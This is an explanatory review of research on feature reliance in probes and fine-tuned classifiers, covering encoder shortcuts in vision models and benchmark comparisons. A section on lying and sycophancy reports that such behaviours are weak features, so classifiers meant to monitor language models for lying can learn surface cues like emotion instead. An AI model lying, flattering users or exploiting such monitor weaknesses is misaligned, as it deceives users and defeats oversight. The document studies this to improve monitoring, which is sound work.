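An August 2026 study compared probes on a frozen language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with full fine-tuning of the same model. It used 37 text features, ranging from spelling and language to tone, lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 allowed all four combinations of feature values. The researchers trained on each of these pairs with the correlation running both ways, such as Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests.

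Another language model wrote most of the passages. It drew the topics for both classes from the same pool, so that topic would not give the label away, and a third model checked that each passage had the two intended properties. The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier:

- a full fine-tune of the model, which reads the passage and a question about its category and answers X or Y
- a linear probe on the frozen model's activations, averaged over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the passage
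- a linear probe on the frozen model's activations at the final token of the question, where the model is about to answer

The researchers scored each comparison between two features in log-odds, measured in nats. A score of 2 nats means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Suppose a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose assigns Spanish prose to the Spanish code class by 7 nats and English code to the English prose class by 5. The classifier then favors language over the difference between code and prose by the average of the two, 6 nats.

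The study found that one number per feature, its strength, is enough to predict most of these margins. If features $A$ and $B$ have strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$, the margin of $A$ over $B$ is approximately $s_A - s_B$. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the expected result of a game between them.

For example, suppose language beats code by 6 nats, code beats lying by 5 and language beats lying by 10. No three strengths fit these invented margins exactly, but least squares gives 5.33 for language, −0.33 for code and −5 for lying. The predicted margins are then 5.67, 4.67 and 10.33, each off by a third of a nat. We can test the method by leaving out the contest between language and lying. The other two margins add up to 11 nats, so the method correctly predicts that language will win, by a margin close to the actual 10.

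The researchers ran this test for every pair, refitting the strengths without it each time. The table compares full fine-tuning with the probes.

| | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out winners predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| Consistent triples (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C) | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Rank correlation with the same method on four other models | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
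| Average shift when the losing feature is made more intense | 0.22 nats | 3.7 nats |

Fine-tuning was less predictable partly because it was less stable. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. For both methods, the ranking did not extend straightforwardly to an experiment with six features and six classes.

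### Why one number works for probes

For the probe that averages over the passage, a feature's strength closely follows the difference it makes to the average activations. A short calculation shows why. Let $d_1$ be the difference between the average representations of Spanish and English passages, with code and prose equally common in both, and let $d_2$ be the same for code and prose. If the two effects simply add up around a centre $m$, the averages are

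$$\text{Spanish code: } m + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2), \qquad \text{English prose: } m - \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2),$$

$$\text{Spanish prose: } m + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2), \qquad \text{English code: } m - \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2).$$

A probe with a strong penalty on its weights points roughly along the difference between the two training averages, $d_1 + d_2$. Relative to the centre, its score for an average Spanish prose passage is therefore

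$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)\cdot(d_1 - d_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|d_1\|^2 - \|d_2\|^2\right).$$

If language shifts the average activation by a distance of 3 and code shifts it by 2, the score is 2.5 and the probe gives Spanish prose the same label as Spanish code. The terms that involve both features cancel, so each feature's contribution, called its strength, depends only on the size of its own shift. Probes rely more on high-variance directions for the same reason, since a feature that shifts the activations further also creates more variance.

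The calculation also predicts that reversing the correlation won't change which feature a model learns, because $d_1 - d_2$ and $d_1 + d_2$ swap places. This held for the probes almost every time, but sometimes failed for fine-tuning. For example, the fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were cheerful and hedged ones were sad, but learned confidence when the moods were switched. Such changes in the learned feature were more common when the two features were correlated in the activations, but the researchers could not find a rule that predicted them.

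### Why fine-tuning ranks features differently

The rank correlation between probe strength and fine-tuning strength was 0.63 across all 37 features. The researchers call this weak, but the correlation depends heavily on the choice of features, and it was 0.87 for an earlier set of 21. The features added later included those on which the two methods disagree most: safety-related behaviours and small planted marks, such as the word "walnut" inserted once. Many of the planted marks were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the average activations would suggest.

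A single word has little effect on an average over a whole passage, but fine-tuning can train the model's attention to find that word and carry its information to the point where the model answers. The researchers suspect that this explains the gap but did not confirm it.

Part of the disagreement may therefore come from which token positions each classifier uses, rather than from whether the encoder is frozen. The activation difference at the final token had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for the difference averaged over the passage. Final-token probes on three other models also gave rankings that correlated with Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning ranking, at 0.86 to 0.89. A probe on a frozen encoder can predict much of which features a fine-tuned classifier will favor if it uses the right token position.

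Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found an even closer link between probes and fine-tuning on a different task. They took relations that language models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. After full fine-tuning on some of the places, they tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations, accuracy on subjects left out of fine-tuning correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning. This held in all eleven models, and the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, the number of answers, the number of training examples, and how common the subjects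 were in pretraining text.

The probe also helped to predict the fine-tuned models' errors. Its top three answers accounted for 21.5% of them, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors between subjects.

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Mehri and Schütze test whether fine-tuning can build on one feature that explains the labels, while the contests test which of two usable features the fine-tuned model will rely on. Their probe also measures something different, because it whitens the 16 directions of highest variance before reading them, so a feature gains nothing from being large within those directions. Linear readability before fine-tuning is a good guide to whether a model can generalise from a feature, but the size of a feature's effect on the average activations is a poorer guide to whether the fine-tuned model will rely on it over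 another.

### Naming the intended feature

A person who knows which feature should determine the label can name it in the prompt. In the August 2026 study, for example, the researchers told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Naming a feature made the fine-tuned model rely on it more in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the model had relied more on the competing feature. The model relied less on a few of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because it already relied on them almost as much as it could.

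Naming the feature in the instruction barely affected the probe that averages over the passage, even though the instruction came first and the model could use it while processing the passage. The instruction is identical for both classes, so it can help a linear head only by changing how the model represents the differences between passages, and the activations on the passage hardly changed. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model's answer to a question, and the question's wording can change which differences affect that answer.

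### Lying and sycophancy

Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t") were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This matters for anyone who trains a classifier to monitor a language model for such behaviour. If the examples of lying are also more emotional than the honest ones, the classifier will probably learn to detect emotion.

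One possible explanation is that the lying in these passages was too subtle, since a single false claim was enough for a passage to count as lying. The researchers tested this by making every sentence an obvious lie. One passage, written in a flat tone, attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. A classifier that had to choose between tone and truthfulness still labelled it by tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats. Intensifying all the features that could be intensified reversed 58% of the close contests under fine-tuning, but not the decisive ones. With probes, it reversed only one of 663 contests.

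Model size mattered more for some behaviours than for others. In Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning results improved considerably for harmful advice but less for lying and sycophancy. Naming the feature in the prompt worked well at that size for all the safety-related features, including lying.

The study's lead researcher thinks at least one of its conclusions is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main worry is the pipeline that generated the passages, which the researcher only spot-checked. A language model asked to lie may also change its style in ways nobody requested, and the checks covered only the two intended features.

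Passage length predicted the winning feature only 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout 50%, which is no better than guessing. A model based on word counts reached about 67%, though features such as language naturally change the vocabulary. An unintended difference in style can't easily explain why lying came out weak, because it would give a classifier another way to detect lying and make lying look stronger. A small model's failure to recognise the false claims could explain the weak result.

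### Adding counterexamples

In the contests, as in the grammar experiments, counterexamples moved classifiers towards the weaker feature. The shift there depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data, for both probes and fine-tuning. The same was true in the max-margin example with grass and muzzles. Lovering and colleagues started every grammar dataset from 2,000 examples, so number and share rose together and their results can't separate the two.

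The researchers also tried adding a third combination to the training data. For example, a classifier meant to detect code would also train on English code, labelled as code, leaving only Spanish prose for testing. This shifted nearly every contest by 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifier labelled the held-out combination correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, mostly for safety-related behaviours such as lying.

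These failures are possible because the three combinations fit more than one rule. "Code" fits them all, but so does "code or Spanish", which gives the wrong answer on Spanish prose. A classifier can learn from one kind of counterexample that the shortcut feature isn't required for a label, and still treat that feature as enough to assign it.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar problem when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The model earned a high reward for writing positive text when the prompt contained a core feature and negative text when it did not. The harder the core feature was to extract, the more counterexamples the model needed before it stopped responding to the spurious feature alone. Three tasks of increasing difficulty required counterexample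 rates of 1%, 5% and 50%. On most tasks, however, the counterexamples did not reliably teach the model to respond to the core feature when the spurious one was absent, a combination that never appeared in training. The results exclude runs in which training failed to produce a good policy.

### Where the preferences come from

These experiments measure how much a classifier relies on each feature, but they can't establish whether it inherited that reliance from pretraining, because they have no control encoder. They show that the geometry of a pretrained model influences the classifier built on it, but not which part of pretraining produced that geometry, or whether pretraining produced it at all.

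The probe ranking was almost identical in models from different developers, perhaps because similar pretraining text gave them all the same geometry. But leetspeak alters words throughout a passage, so it would probably shift the average activations of a network with random weights too. Running the contests on an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B would help show whether the ranking depends on pretraining.

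Later training can change which feature a model relies on. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of training on them. On MultiNLI, the language model davinci tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 tended to use entailment. Instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, which would have already taught text-davinci-002 to use the intended feature.

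In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch on datasets of 1 million to 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks that paired a grammatical feature with a surface one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains "the".

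Most of the models could learn either feature when it was the only one that predicted the label, although two of the grammatical features required around 100 million words of pretraining. When both features predicted the label, all the models trained from scratch generally relied on the surface feature, and only RoBERTa-base relied on the grammatical one with any regularity. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the grammatical feature. Those trained on 1 billion words switched when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples, while those trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%.

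Pretraining therefore affects which features a fine-tuned classifier uses, and a model can represent a feature long before it has had enough pretraining to rely on that feature after fine-tuning. But Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text rather than one specific association within it, and RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on a wider range of sources, so its greater use of grammatical features can't be traced to any particular regularity in its pretraining data.

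## Shortcuts observed in released encoders and in the classifiers built on them

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in encoders that are already in use, training only a new head. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues did this with four encoders pretrained without class labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's cues. The shortcuts they found involve printed text and people, which are visible to the eye, unlike the camera and JPEG traces described earlier or the hospital signatures in tissue images.

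### A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP

The medical example simulates the start of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available. Kauffmann and colleagues took 342 positive and 193 negative chest X-rays from a collection on GitHub and added 2,597 negative ones from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the pandemic. They passed the images through PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions, and fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features.

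On 140 test images, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) of 88.6%. It classified all 45 NIH images correctly but labelled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images as COVID-19, a false positive rate of 40%. With 25 images, that rate has a sampling error of about ±10 percentage points. On the GitHub images alone, balanced accuracy was 75.2%.

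To find out why PubMedCLIP represents two X-rays as similar, the researchers took the dot product of their representations and traced it back through the network, dividing it among pairs of image patches by how much each pair contributed. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the main contributions came from text-like annotations in both images, not from the lungs.

This matters for the diagnosis because the classifier was a support vector machine, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. Heatmaps of the classifier's own decisions also highlighted annotations, which largely provided the evidence for COVID-19. The evidence against it came from marks in the upper right corner, which the NIH negatives share. The GitHub negatives have different marks, which would explain why the classifier labels so many of them positive.

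But these results don't show how much of the problem comes from the encoder. Every positive image came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training images came from NIH, so source and label are correlated in the downstream data. In the extreme case, all positives come from one dataset and all negatives from another. Joseph Janizek, who studied such classifiers at the University of Washington, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the university's Allen School (2021). A network trained on such data can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease, however it was pretrained.

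A rule that used only this cue, calling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative, would get all 70 positive test images and 45 of the 70 negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%. The classifier scored only 6.5 points higher. It did use something beyond the source, since the rule would score 50% on the GitHub images alone.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested only PubMedCLIP on the X-rays. Fitting the same classifier to an encoder that responds less to text and comparing the false positive rates would show how much the encoder contributes. They also didn't remove the text to see whether the diagnoses changed. Some of the GitHub negatives may simply look more like COVID-19 than the NIH images do.

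The researchers' institute, BIFOLD, also claims in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its use of text from CLIP. This is plausible because CLIP also relies on text, but the radiology training could have encouraged this reliance independently. Testing an encoder trained only on the radiology images and captions would help settle the question.

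### Logos on trucks

Kauffmann and colleagues compared four encoders on ordinary photographs by fitting linear classifiers to each with the same downstream data. The encoders were CLIP, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels, and two models that learn from unlabelled images, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. One task was to tell apart eight kinds of truck, and the other was to tell apart sixteen kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

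| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

In ImageNet, some photographs of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test images, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or 18 images. The other encoders lost at most 0.6 points. After the change, 43 of CLIP's 78 errors were trucks of other kinds that it labelled as garbage trucks. Such mistakes made up less than 15% of the other encoders' errors. (The supplement's text gives somewhat higher accuracies on the unedited trucks than its table does, but also puts CLIP's loss at almost five points.)

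This test isolates the encoder's contribution much better than the COVID-19 case. All the heads were trained on the same truck photographs, so each could learn the link between logos and garbage trucks. The edit changes only the logo, and the results for the other encoders show how much accuracy any network loses when a corner of the picture is covered. Subtracting their losses leaves a drop of about four points that depends on the choice of CLIP.

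CLIP differs from the other encoders in many ways, but Kauffmann and colleagues also ran a closer control, removing the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Removing one raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 83.8%, and removing five raised it to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed at about 85%. Removing twenty lowered both to 81.2%. The shortcut therefore depended on a few text features in the encoder that the classifier did not need.

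### People in photographs of fish

The evidence on fish is weaker. Anglers pose with their catch, so people appear in many ImageNet photographs of some kinds of fish, such as tench and coho salmon. The researchers used an object detector to select test images with people in them, then reweighted the classes so that a person's presence gave less information about the kind of fish. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins, compared with 2.7 for CLIP and 2.0 for the supervised network.

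SimCLR's accuracy was almost the same on images with and without people. It could still have used people as a shortcut, because a classifier that does so can make mistakes on both kinds of images. It might mistake a goldfish for a coho when a person is in the picture, and miss a coho swimming alone. The supervised network lost more accuracy than SimCLR on the images without people, so these accuracies alone don't show that SimCLR relied on people more than the supervised network did.

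The types of error are better evidence. On images with people, over 70% of the mistakes by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were to label the image as one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. Heatmaps are consistent with this, highlighting people's bodies for SimCLR and Barlow Twins and the fish for the supervised network.

The supervised network is an imperfect control, however, because it learned to recognise these sixteen kinds of fish from their labels during pretraining and so could classify them with less help from a cue such as the presence of people. Photographs with people also differ from the rest in other ways, such as showing fish out of the water, and the reweighting left an effective sample of at most ten images per class. Editing people out of the photographs would test reliance on them more directly.

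### How the pretraining objective could produce each shortcut

SimCLR and Barlow Twins take two random crops of a photograph, alter their colours and train the encoder to give both crops similar representations. Both methods also keep the representations of all photographs from becoming the same, SimCLR by pushing apart those of different photographs and Barlow Twins in another way. If an angler stands in the middle of the picture, part of the person probably appears in both crops. The encoder can then match the crops by the person, so training does little to make it represent the fish in detail. A logo in the corner is missing from many crops, so it is less useful for matching.

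CLIP matches pictures with captions. Text in a picture often helps with this, because the caption may contain the same words or name the same company. Faces also help when captions name people. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP focused on the angler's face, while the other two encoders focused on the body.

These explanations fit the observations, but nobody trained new encoders to test them, for example by changing the crop size in SimCLR or training CLIP on pictures with the text blurred out. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts come less from the pretraining data than from the learning method. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network all learned from ImageNet photographs, so the differences between them support a role for the method. CLIP learned from different pictures and by a different method, so its response to logos could be due to either or both.

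If the explanation for CLIP is right, a shortcut can arise without any false association in pretraining. Reading text helps CLIP match images to captions, but it becomes a shortcut when a head learns from downstream photographs in which garbage trucks tend to have logos. The truck test shows that an encoder can make a classifier more dependent on a feature, but it doesn't show bias transfer in the strict sense.

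A classifier built on a pretrained encoder may also have a weakness that the encoder did not cause. Kauffmann and colleagues tested PatchCore, which detects factory defects by comparing a pretrained network's features with those of flawless products. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the test images, its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The score of a simple detector that compares pixels directly, without an encoder, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Both detectors had relied on fine detail that the smoother method removes. PatchCore still scored 0.96 after the switch when the images were blurred in both training and testing.

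### Attention heads that read text in CLIP

More recent work locates CLIP's response to text in particular attention heads. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps an extra vector, the class token, that collects information about the whole picture. An attention head gives each patch a weight, averages information from the patches using those weights, and adds the result to the class token. (It has nothing to do with the classification head at the end of the network.)

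Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, pasted the name of a wrong object onto photographs and found that a linear probe on CLIP's final layer could identify the pasted word with over 99% accuracy. They then ranked the attention heads by how strongly each attended to text and switched off some of the highest-ranked, at most about a tenth of all heads. CLIP's predictions had depended on these heads, because switching them off raised accuracy on the altered photographs by 17 to 22 points in five versions of the model. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell by less than one point.

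The highest-ranked attention head in the smallest model also responded more strongly to some ordinary ImageNet photographs than to others, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in the ones that drew stronger responses. The features that make CLIP vulnerable to an attack can thus also respond to text that happens to appear in a downstream dataset. However, the accuracy tests did not use a trained classifier head. CLIP chose the class whose name best matched the image, so a pasted class name was an unusually strong cue.

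In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that attention weights do not show what the attended patches contain. They selected heads by the features those heads encode and directed the heads' attention away from the image patches. On one set of photographs with misleading text, this raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for Hufe and colleagues' method. On another set, both methods reached 70.9%. Attention seems useful for finding the heads that carry text, but it is not always the best guide.

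### An attention head that looks at the corners of X-rays

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They gave it 200 chest X-rays from the GitHub collection that Kauffmann and colleagues used. On the first X-ray they looked at, one head in the eighth layer put 34.6% of its attention on a corner patch with a printed annotation. No other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch.

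They counted 123 of the 200 images as affected, meaning that this head's attention per patch was more than twice as high in the top left corner as in the centre, where the lungs are. Averaged over the affected images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention. This is well below the 34.6% given above, but more than the 4.6% they would get if attention were uniform.

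To test whether the annotation attracted the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled the corner with texture resembling the surrounding image. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and did not change in the others. This shows that something in the corner had attracted the head, but not that the head responds to text specifically. A plain grey patch in the corner attracted even more attention than the original image, and they describe the head as a detector of contrast in the corner. The increase for the lungs is also partly arithmetic, because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a decrease in the corner must raise attention elsewhere.

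They then fully fine-tuned the network on 200 X-rays for 15 epochs. Of the 123 affected images, 121 remained affected. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2, so the head had changed somewhat. When they trained only the last two layers instead, 122 images remained affected. That result can't show whether the corner attention survives fine-tuning, because changes to later layers cannot alter the attention of a head in the eighth layer.

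Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the head's behaviour persisted through training because annotations help to predict disease. It would also persist if the head's output barely affected the prediction, because the gradients would then be too small to change the head much. A small dataset or a small learning rate, as in Lubana and colleagues' experiments, could have the same result.

### Persistent attention and null ablations

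Muhumuza and Kalenzi found no sign that predictions depended on the head. Switching it off in a publicly available chest X-ray classifier changed the predicted diagnosis for 6 of the 123 affected images (4.9%) and 4 of the 77 others (5.2%). In a second classifier, only one prediction changed. Switching off three heads in the first classifier changed 9.8% of predictions for affected images and 11.7% for the others. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant.

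They interpret this as evidence that many parts of the network carry the annotation signal, so removing a few heads makes no difference. This is possible, but the results fit equally well if the classifiers don't use the annotations. The three-head test does little to decide between these explanations, because the researchers chose the two extra heads for their narrowly focused attention and did not show that either attends to annotations. They also ran these tests on different classifiers from the one they had fine-tuned, so the persistent attention and the null results come from different networks.

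The null results also do not prove that the head has no effect. Because so few predictions changed, the test could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points between how often switching off one head changed the diagnosis for affected images and how often it did so for the others. Hufe and colleagues showed that switching off heads can reveal a text shortcut when predictions depend on one, but in some models they removed a larger share of the network's heads.

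The step from attention to prediction can fail at several points. A head adds to the class token

$$W \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention to patch $j$, $v_j$ is the information the head takes from that patch, and $W$ is a matrix that maps the result back into the network's representation. A large $a_j$ adds little if $v_j$ is small. Even a large contribution has no effect on the diagnosis if the later layers and the classification head give no weight to its direction. And if $v_j$ is much the same for X-rays with and without the disease, it cannot help to tell them apart.

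A patch's vector may hold information from other parts of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that many vision transformers store information about the whole image in some patches in uniform areas, and that these patches hold little information about their own location. A head that attends to a dark corner could be using this whole-image information. That is unlikely to explain the attention in most of the affected X-rays, because their corners had more contrast than the others and filling them in reduced the attention. However, Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not check what information the corner patches held.

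Muhumuza and Kalenzi could have tested more directly whether the fine-tuned network relied on the annotations. They had already made copies of all 200 X-rays with the corner filled in, but they compared only the attention on the two versions, not the predicted diagnoses. Comparing the diagnoses, as Phuntsho and colleagues recommend, would detect such reliance no matter how many heads carried the signal. Repeating the comparison on a network fine-tuned from a different encoder would also begin to show how much of any reliance came from pretraining.

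## Comparing pretrained image backbones on spurious-correlation benchmarks

Encoders are much harder to rank on a benchmark such as Waterbirds when their scores come from different papers. The tests of CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on trucks and fish allow a more direct comparison because they used the same downstream data for every encoder.

The worst-group accuracy reported for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds varies by about 24 points across three papers, which is more than many of the differences between encoders. After ordinary training on the benchmark, it was 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues'. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports 51.0%, using a deliberately simple training setup and a different evaluation set.

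### What a fair comparison needs

The downstream data should be the same for every encoder, including the strength of the correlation and the number of minority examples. The type of head and any rescaling of the features should also be the same, since Holstege and colleagues changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points just by whitening the features.

It is fairer to choose the penalty on the head's weights separately for each encoder, by the same rule, than to use the same penalty for all of them. Suppose two encoders produce identical representations, except that the second one's numbers are ten times as large. A head on the second encoder needs weights only a tenth as large, so the same penalty restrains it a hundred times less. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of brain-wave encoders, is a good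 example of this approach. It tries seven penalty strengths for each probe, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and uses the test data only afterwards. All 840 of its candidate fits converged.

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels and usually gives a higher worst-group score than choosing them by average accuracy, so a table shouldn't mix results from the two methods.

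Image resolution is easy to overlook because it depends on the encoder as well as the input file. A vision transformer with 32-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, while one with 14-pixel patches divides it into 256. The second encoder can therefore represent a small bird in more detail.

Repeating a run with new random seeds may not show how certain a ranking is. Octadion and colleagues got identical standard heads for every seed because their logistic regression solver doesn't depend on the seed. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of training and test images.

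### Better recognition or less reliance?

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if it reports only worst-group accuracy. Suppose a classifier follows the background on a fraction $r$ of photographs, whatever animal they show. On the rest it ignores the background and gives the right answer with probability $q$. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{usual background: } r + (1-r)\,q, \qquad \text{unusual background: } (1-r)\,q.$$

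Here are two encoders whose classifiers follow the background equally often:

| Encoder | $r$ | $q$ | Usual background | Unusual background | Answers that change when the background is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 75% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 95% | 96% | 76% | 20% |

Worst-group accuracy is 16 points higher with encoder B only because B recognises animals better. If B's classifier followed the background on 25% of photographs, its worst-group accuracy would still be 71%, well above A's, although it would rely on the background more.

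In this example, the gap between the two groups equals the classifier's reliance on the background, but real groups also differ in how hard they are to classify. Besides swapping the backgrounds, researchers can compare classifiers with equal average accuracy. Octadion and colleagues recommend this for a related comparison between training methods, but they could do it for only one of their eight combinations of encoder and dataset because the accuracies rarely overlapped.

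This problem is probably common. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that, across fine-tuning methods, accuracy on shifted data closely tracks ordinary accuracy. If this also holds across encoders, a generally better encoder will tend to look more robust too.

### DINOv2 at four sizes

Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, fitted logistic regressions to frozen features from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta pretrained without labels. One benchmark uses photographs of cats and dogs from MetaShift, a collection sorted by context. In the training set, all the cats are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors. The test set reverses this. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The enlarged images are 518 pixels wide instead of 224.

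| Model (parameters) | MetaShift | MetaShift, enlarged | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, enlarged | Waterbirds, balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (21 million) | 56.0 | 60.9 | 72.7 | 81.6 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B (86 million) | 68.2 | 73.9 | 84.0 | 89.9 | 94.0 |
| ViT-L (300 million) | 79.2 | 82.4 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 |
| ViT-G (1.1 billion) | 76.8 | – | 92.8 | – | 96.4 |

Larger models generally did better, but the order of the top two depended on the benchmark. I wouldn't read much into the 2.4-point gap between them on MetaShift.

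The MetaShift scores also can't show whether a higher-scoring classifier follows the background less or recognises animals better. The test set reverses the correlation, so it measures only $(1-r)\,q$, which rises in either case. Testing the same probes on new photographs of indoor cats and outdoor dogs would help to distinguish the two.

On Waterbirds, ViT-G leads ViT-S by 20 points with ordinary probes but by only 6 with balanced heads. The small model's representation therefore contains most of the information a head needs to recognise the birds, and much of the large model's advantage is that an ordinary probe makes better use of its features.

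Rammohan and colleagues enlarged the images by interpolating between existing pixels, which adds no detail but gives the transformer 1,369 patches instead of 256. This put ViT-B with enlarged images slightly ahead of ViT-L with ordinary ones on Waterbirds.

Cropping each MetaShift image to its centre raised ViT-S's score from 56.0% to 61.3% but lowered ViT-G's from 76.8% to 74.8%. On Waterbirds, the same crop helped both models, probably because the birds are usually near the centre and the crop removes much of the background. An encoder's apparent robustness can therefore depend on how the animal is framed in the image.

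### Four encoders on Waterbirds and CelebA

Octadion and colleagues compared four frozen encoders by fitting logistic regressions with a fixed penalty to their standardised features. They also fitted heads with methods that use group labels, such as training on balanced groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for the standard head and the best head that used group labels.

| Encoder | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group labels | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group labels |
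|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on the benchmark | 51.0 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 85.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30–63 | 83.8 | 30–63 | 90.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84 | 94.9 | 20.3 | 84.6 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 30–63 | 87.7 | 26.3 | 87.4 |

The ranges run from the lowest result to the highest. Only DINOv2 on Waterbirds reached 63% with a standard head, and only DINOv2 and the supervised transformer on CelebA fell below 30%.

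DINOv2 has the best standard score on Waterbirds and the worst on CelebA, so neither benchmark gives a general ranking. The Waterbirds result is well supported, since Rammohan and colleagues also got 84.0% with a DINOv2 model of this size. Part of DINOv2's lead on Waterbirds reflects better recognition. It averaged 98.3% accuracy on Waterbirds images with a 95% correlation, while the others averaged between 93.2% and 94.4%.

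The reversal may occur because a bird and its background occupy different parts of the picture, whereas hair colour and gender belong to the same person. An encoder that represents the main object clearly may therefore help with classifying birds but not hair colour. Rammohan and colleagues found that DINOv2's attention on CelebA mostly went to the face or lower body rather than the hair.

Gender only partly explains the low CelebA scores. A probe on the smallest DINOv2 model tested by Rammohan and colleagues correctly classified 31.1% of blond men, 78.8% of blond women, and at least 95% of people who weren't blond. Blond hair is rare in the training data, so the probe tends to miss it in both sexes, though far more often in men.

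Heads that use group labels raised DINOv2's CelebA score from 20.3% to 84.6%, so its representation contains usable information about hair colour. With standard heads, the six-point difference between DINOv2 and the supervised transformer is less certain than it looks, because the evaluation set included only about 280 blond men.

ResNet-50 cannot be compared fairly with the other three encoders because Octadion and colleagues trained the whole network on each benchmark's biased data before freezing it, whereas the other three came straight from pretraining.

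### Image-text and self-supervised encoders

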